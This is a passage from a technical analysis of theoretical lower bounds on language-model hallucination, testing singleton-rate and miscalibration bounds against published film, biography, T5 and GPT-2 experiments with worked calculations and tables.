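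The film samples also behave like independent draws. In the 2025 version, Miao and Kearns drew 5,000 rows from a pool built on 20,000 film facts. If all the facts were equally common, the singleton rate would be about e^(−5,000/20,000), or 78%. They report about 80% with the most even Pareto counts they tried.

The fine-tuning data are harder to reconcile with independent draws. Miao and Kearns made 10,000 biographies and report singleton rates of up to 99.8%. If all 10,000 were equally common, drawing 10,000 examples would give a singleton rate of about 37%, and drawing 1,000 would give about 90%. An expected rate of 99.8% would require drawing only about 20 examples, and uneven counts would lower the rate further. Perhaps the source list was longer than 10,000, or perhaps each chosen biography was put into the training set an assigned number of times. In the second case, the singleton rate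 could not be used to estimate the missing mass. For example, a training set that contains every biography exactly once has a singleton rate of 100% and a missing mass of zero. Until the sampling method is clarified, it is safer not to put the fine-tuning numbers into the bound.

### The size of the error terms

The bound subtracts a sampling term, √(6 ln(6/δ)/n), because the singleton rate is only an estimate of the missing mass. The table shows this term, in percentage points, for several numbers of training examples. The last two rows are for the substitute bound of Miao and Kearns and the 2025 theorem about prompts.

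| Error term | 5,000 examples | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 bound, 95% confidence | 7.6 | 5.4 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 2024 bound, 99% confidence | 8.8 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Substitute bound with 200 bins, 99% confidence | 21 | 15 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| 2025 bound for prompts, 99% confidence | 122 | 90 | 33 | 12 |

A few thousand examples are enough for a useful test of the 2024 bound. An experimenter who built the source can run an even better test, because they know the probability of every fact and can add up the missing mass directly. Das and Srivastava state Kalai and Vempala's result in terms of the missing mass, without the sampling term.

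These terms are also conservative. For 10,000 independent draws, the singleton rate is typically within about one percentage point of the missing mass. The values in the table are larger because the guarantee has to hold for every possible source.

### The miscalibration that the film results require

In the published film experiment, the hallucination rate reaches about 50% at a singleton rate of 100%, with 10,000 training rows. At 95% confidence, the bound can only hold if miscalibration is at least

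> 1 − 0.50 − 0.054 ≈ 0.45

The 2025 version used 5,000 rows and reports a 45% hallucination rate at a singleton rate of 80%. The same calculation gives a lower bound of 0.80 − 0.45 − 0.076, or about 0.27.

The method of measuring miscalibration loosens the bound somewhat. For each bin, Miao and Kearns take the difference between the source's total probability and the model's, then add up these differences. They treat the sum as the miscalibration in the theorem, but the two are equal only if all the statements in each bin have the same probability. Kalai and Vempala prove that the sum can understate miscalibration by up to the relative width of the bins, here 0.1, and they subtract that amount from the bound. A sum of 0.35 would therefore be enough to satisfy the bound at a singleton rate of 100%.

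Miao and Kearns plot miscalibration but don't list its values, and they don't add it to the hallucination rate to see how close the total comes to the singleton rate. For a bigram model, however, one can roughly work out the miscalibration.

### Why the floor is zero for a bigram model

A bigram model built from plain counts can't produce the name of a film missing from its training rows, so it assigns that film's row a probability of exactly zero, even though the row is true. All the rows with zero probability form one group. This group holds nearly all of the missing mass under the source, so miscalibration is at least about as large as the missing mass.

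The floor on the hallucination rate is the missing mass minus miscalibration, so for such a model it is about zero or negative at every singleton rate. At a singleton rate of 100%, miscalibration is close to 1, more than twice the 0.45 that the bound requires. The inequality holds easily, but it would also hold if the model never hallucinated.

Wider bins wouldn't change this. Possible rows vastly outnumber the rows that the model can produce. If a bin contains both rows the model can produce and rows it can't, averaging spreads almost all of the source's probability over the rows it can't.

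This would also explain why miscalibration in the lowest-confidence bin shrank towards zero as singleton rates fell, since the missing films should be in that bin.

The table compares a bigram model with two simple programs for a source with a missing mass of 50%, ignoring the error terms. The program that recites or guesses is Kalai and Vempala's memorizing algorithm.

| Program | Hallucination rate | Miscalibration | Floor |
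|---|---|---|---|
| Recite a known fact half the time, otherwise guess | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Always copy a training row | 0% | at least 0.5 | at most 0% |
| Bigram model on the published line | about 25% | at least about 0.5 | about 0% or lower |

Only the bigram model is well above its floor, because it joins parts of different training rows, which the theorem doesn't require.

The way the program bins statements could hide this gap. The bins that Miao and Kearns list in the 2025 version approach zero but never include it, whereas Kalai and Vempala add a separate bin for statements with zero probability. Miscalibration is half the sum of the differences across all bins, so if the program left out the zero bin, it would report a miscalibration of about 0.5 instead of 1 at a singleton rate of 100%. Hallucination and miscalibration would then add up to 100%, and the model would appear to be exactly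 at the lower bound.

Smoothing would make a bigram model a better test. This technique reserves part of a model's output for combinations it hasn't seen, and the Good-Turing estimate is one way to decide how much. Suppose the singleton rate is 50% and the model reserves half of its output for random rows, drawn from lists that also include items from unseen films. Nearly all the random rows are false, as are a quarter of the other rows, so the model hallucinates about 62.5% of the time. The model now gives unseen films some probability, so the floor on its hallucination rate can be well above zero. An experimenter could then test whether the hallucination rate stays above the floor as both change.

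### The slope of one half

If miscalibration were constant, the minimum hallucination rate set by the bound would rise by one point for each point of singleton rate, but the published hallucination rate rises only about half as fast. For the bound to hold at the published rates, miscalibration must be at least half the singleton rate, minus 0.054. That is about 0.05 at a singleton rate of 20% and 0.25 at 60%, so a well-calibrated model could not hallucinate as little as the published rates at the highest singleton rates.

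In these runs, miscalibration rose with the singleton rate, which makes the slope compatible with the bound. A constant miscalibration of 0.45 would also have satisfied the bound everywhere. The bound doesn't predict the slope, since a model with the same miscalibration could have hallucinated much more.

#### Why the fitted coefficients varied

The bound sets only a minimum hallucination rate, and a model's actual rate can be any amount above it. The bound therefore gives no reason to expect stable coefficients in the equation that Miao and Kearns tried to fit and then dropped.

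The sweeps also can't separate the two influences, because both quantities rise together. Suppose miscalibration is always exactly half the singleton rate. All of these equations then fit the published line perfectly:

- hallucination = 0.5 × singleton rate
- hallucination = singleton rate − miscalibration
- hallucination = 2 × singleton rate − 3 × miscalibration

Selective upweighting changes miscalibration at a constant singleton rate, but the relation between miscalibration and hallucination is far from linear. In the world with two film facts, hallucination fell by about 0.13 percentage points per hundredth of miscalibration when the first fact's count rose from one to two, and by about six points per hundredth when it rose from two to ten.

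#### What the slope depends on instead

For a bigram model, the slope mostly depends on how many rows share an item. If no two rows shared an item, the model would never switch between rows, so it would never hallucinate, even at a singleton rate of 100%. If all the rows pass through the same director and share nothing else, 50% of the output is false with two rows, 67% with three and 75% with four.

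By this reasoning, 50% looks too low for the film data. Each row ends with a genre and a year, and a bigram model chooses the year from the genre alone. If the films in a genre are spread evenly over 50 years, the model picks the right year about 2% of the time, so about 98% of its rows should be false when hardly any row repeats. Real films cluster in some years, but not nearly enough to bring this down to 50%.

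One possible explanation is that the program used two items of context instead of one. In the 2025 pseudocode, the "order" setting is the amount of context, and a programmer might well set it to two for a bigram model. The model would then generate the year based on both the director and the genre, and would mostly get it wrong for directors with several films in one genre. That could plausibly make half of the rows false. This is only a guess, but anyone who repeats the experiment should check the setting, because one more item of context could change the slope more than anything in the theorem.

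### The bound for prompts needs much more data

The 2025 theorem of Kalai and colleagues covers prompts and "I don't know" answers, but its error term, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples, is much larger. For 10,000 examples the term is about 0.90, so even for a perfectly calibrated model the bound is above zero only if the singleton rate is above 90%. Below about 7,900 examples, the error term is greater than one, so the bound is never above zero.

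This also affects the best-known illustration of the theory, in which 20% of birthday facts are singletons and a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. For a model with no calibration gap, the theorem gives these floors:

| Training examples | Guaranteed error rate |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | none |
| 1,000,000 | 7.7% |
| 100,000,000 | 18% |

The lower bound is above zero only when there are more than about 330,000 examples. The 20% in the illustration is therefore the limit for a very large corpus, so it is a reasonable figure for pretraining data but not for a small experiment.

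The matching upper limit is much tighter. With a million examples, Kalai and colleagues guarantee that their memorizing algorithm gets at most about 21% of the birthdays wrong. The theory puts the lowest possible error rate of a calibrated model between 7.7% and 21%. The true value is probably near the upper end, since the singleton rate estimates the missing mass far more accurately than the error term suggests.

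No published singleton experiment was large enough to test this theorem. Uzunoglu and colleagues did use prompts, but their training sets had 4,000 to 20,000 examples, which makes the error term 1.34 for the smallest set and 0.67 for the largest. Even if their chemical systems had counted as singletons in the theorem's sense, the floor would have been zero for most of their singleton rates.

### The substitute bound fails for a model that copies

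Miao and Kearns's substitute bound replaces miscalibration with √(D/2), where D is the binned divergence between the training sample and the model:

> hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − √(D/2) − bin term − sampling term − sparsity term

The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality, under which the total variation distance between two distributions is at most √(D/2). The bin term, which allows for the difference between the sample and the source, is about 0.085 for 200 bins, 10,000 examples and 99% confidence. With the sampling term of 0.062, the total is about 0.15.

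The following calculation, which is not a published result, shows how far a model that only copies its training sample can fall below this bound. If 10,000 examples are drawn from a source with a million equally common facts, about 99% of the examples are singletons. The model repeats these examples at random, so D is zero. According to the inequality, it should hallucinate at least 84% of the time (99 minus 15), but it never hallucinates.

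The bin term fails because the bins depend on a model fitted to the same sample. Here the bins separate the facts in the sample from all others. The sampled facts make up 100% of the sample but only about 1% of the source, a difference of 99 percentage points, while the bin term allows for 8.5.

#### What the divergence measures in a bigram model

The match between D and the true miscalibration in the bigram runs doesn't make the inequality valid, because D can also rise when a bigram model gives some of its probability to new rows, leaving less for the rows in the sample. If half of the output is new and the bins separate new rows from copied ones, D is ln 2, or 0.69, and √(D/2) is 0.59.

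In this case, D measures how much the model invents and does not depend directly on the missing mass. The amount invented and the missing mass both rise in a Pareto sweep, so D and miscalibration rise together. The two are not linked in a copying model, which invents nothing however much is missing from its data. The same applies to a neural network that has memorized most of its fine-tuning set, the kind of model a developer would most want to check.

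#### Using fresh data

A developer can avoid the problem by setting aside part of the data before training and measuring the bins on that part. In the example, the copying model would give zero probability to about 99% of the fresh examples. D would then be infinite, so the inequality would hold but would not give a useful bound.

It would be better to skip D and calculate the total variation distance between the fresh data and the model's bins directly. For the copying model this distance is about 0.99, which correctly lowers the floor to about zero. The direct calculation is also more precise, because Pinsker's inequality is often loose. If the fresh data fall equally into two bins and the model gives them 90% and 10%, the distance is 0.40 but √(D/2) is about 0.51. Using the distance instead of √(D/2) would raise the floor by about ten points in this case.

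Testing on fresh data requires only the model's probability for each statement. The test would still be difficult for ordinary prose, where the same fact can be worded in many ways, but it would work for birthdays or biographies in a fixed format.

### When less hallucination requires more miscalibration

Miao and Kearns describe selective upweighting as giving up calibration to gain accuracy. Under the theorem, this trade is necessary only when a model's hallucination rate is already at the lower bound. A model whose rate is above the bound can hallucinate less without becoming less calibrated, for example by storing facts better.

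Whether the T5-small result implies miscalibration depends on the starting hallucination rate. The singleton rate was 27.65%, so if it estimated the missing mass, the floor for a perfectly calibrated model is at most about 28%. Upweighting lowered hallucination by about 40% from its starting rate. If that rate was above 46%, it ended above 28%, which is possible with perfect calibration. If it was 35%, it ended at 21%, and the model's miscalibration must have been at least about 0.07, ignoring the error terms.

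For the bigram models, the lower bound on hallucination was about zero before any upweighting, so the theorem doesn't explain why their hallucination fell when miscalibration rose. The theorem is also consistent with the increase in hallucination that followed late upweighting in GPT-2, because it sets no upper limit. An upweighting experiment could contradict the theorem only if hallucination fell below the lower bound, and the reported results don't come close to showing that.

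The discovery theorems of Uzunoglu and colleagues leave even more room. When miscalibration and sampling error are negligible, the upper limit on discoveries is larger than the lower limit by a factor of

> β / (α × (1 − ρ))

Here, α and β are the lowest and highest chances that a plausible unseen candidate is true, and ρ is the share of the model's unseen output that is not plausible. With the earlier example values of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, the factor is 8. The singleton rate would have to rise more than eightfold, for instance from 10% to over 80%, before the theorems required any increase in discoveries. Uzunoglu and colleagues estimate ρ by sampling from the model repeatedly, since the same implausible statement rarely comes up twice.

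### Predictions and results

| Prediction | Test | Result | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws from equally common facts give a singleton rate of e^(−n/N) | Film facts, 2025 version (Miao and Kearns) | About 80%, against a predicted 78% | Close |
| Hallucination stays above the singleton rate minus miscalibration and error terms | Film facts in a bigram model (Miao and Kearns) | 50% at a singleton rate of 100%, which requires miscalibration of at least 0.45 | Holds, but the floor is about zero |
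| The floor rises point for point with the singleton rate if miscalibration is constant | Pareto sweeps (Miao and Kearns) | Hallucination rises half as fast, and miscalibration rises too | Right direction, but no test at constant miscalibration |
| More miscalibration permits less hallucination | Selective upweighting (Miao and Kearns) | Lower in the bigram models and T5-small, higher in GPT-2 after late upweighting | Compatible, as any outcome above the floor would be |
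| Prompted models make errors at nearly the singleton rate or more | None large enough | Error term of 90 points at 10,000 examples | Untested |
| The substitute bound holds when D comes from the training sample | Calculation for a copying model | No hallucination, where the bound requires 84% | Fails |
| Nearly all new statements are false when unseen facts follow no pattern | Biographies in n-gram models (Das and Srivastava) | Every new row was false | Exact, but almost guaranteed by the design |
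| Limits on discovery rise with the singleton rate | Materials and DNA (Uzunoglu and colleagues) | Discoveries rose | Right direction, with the limits themselves unknown |
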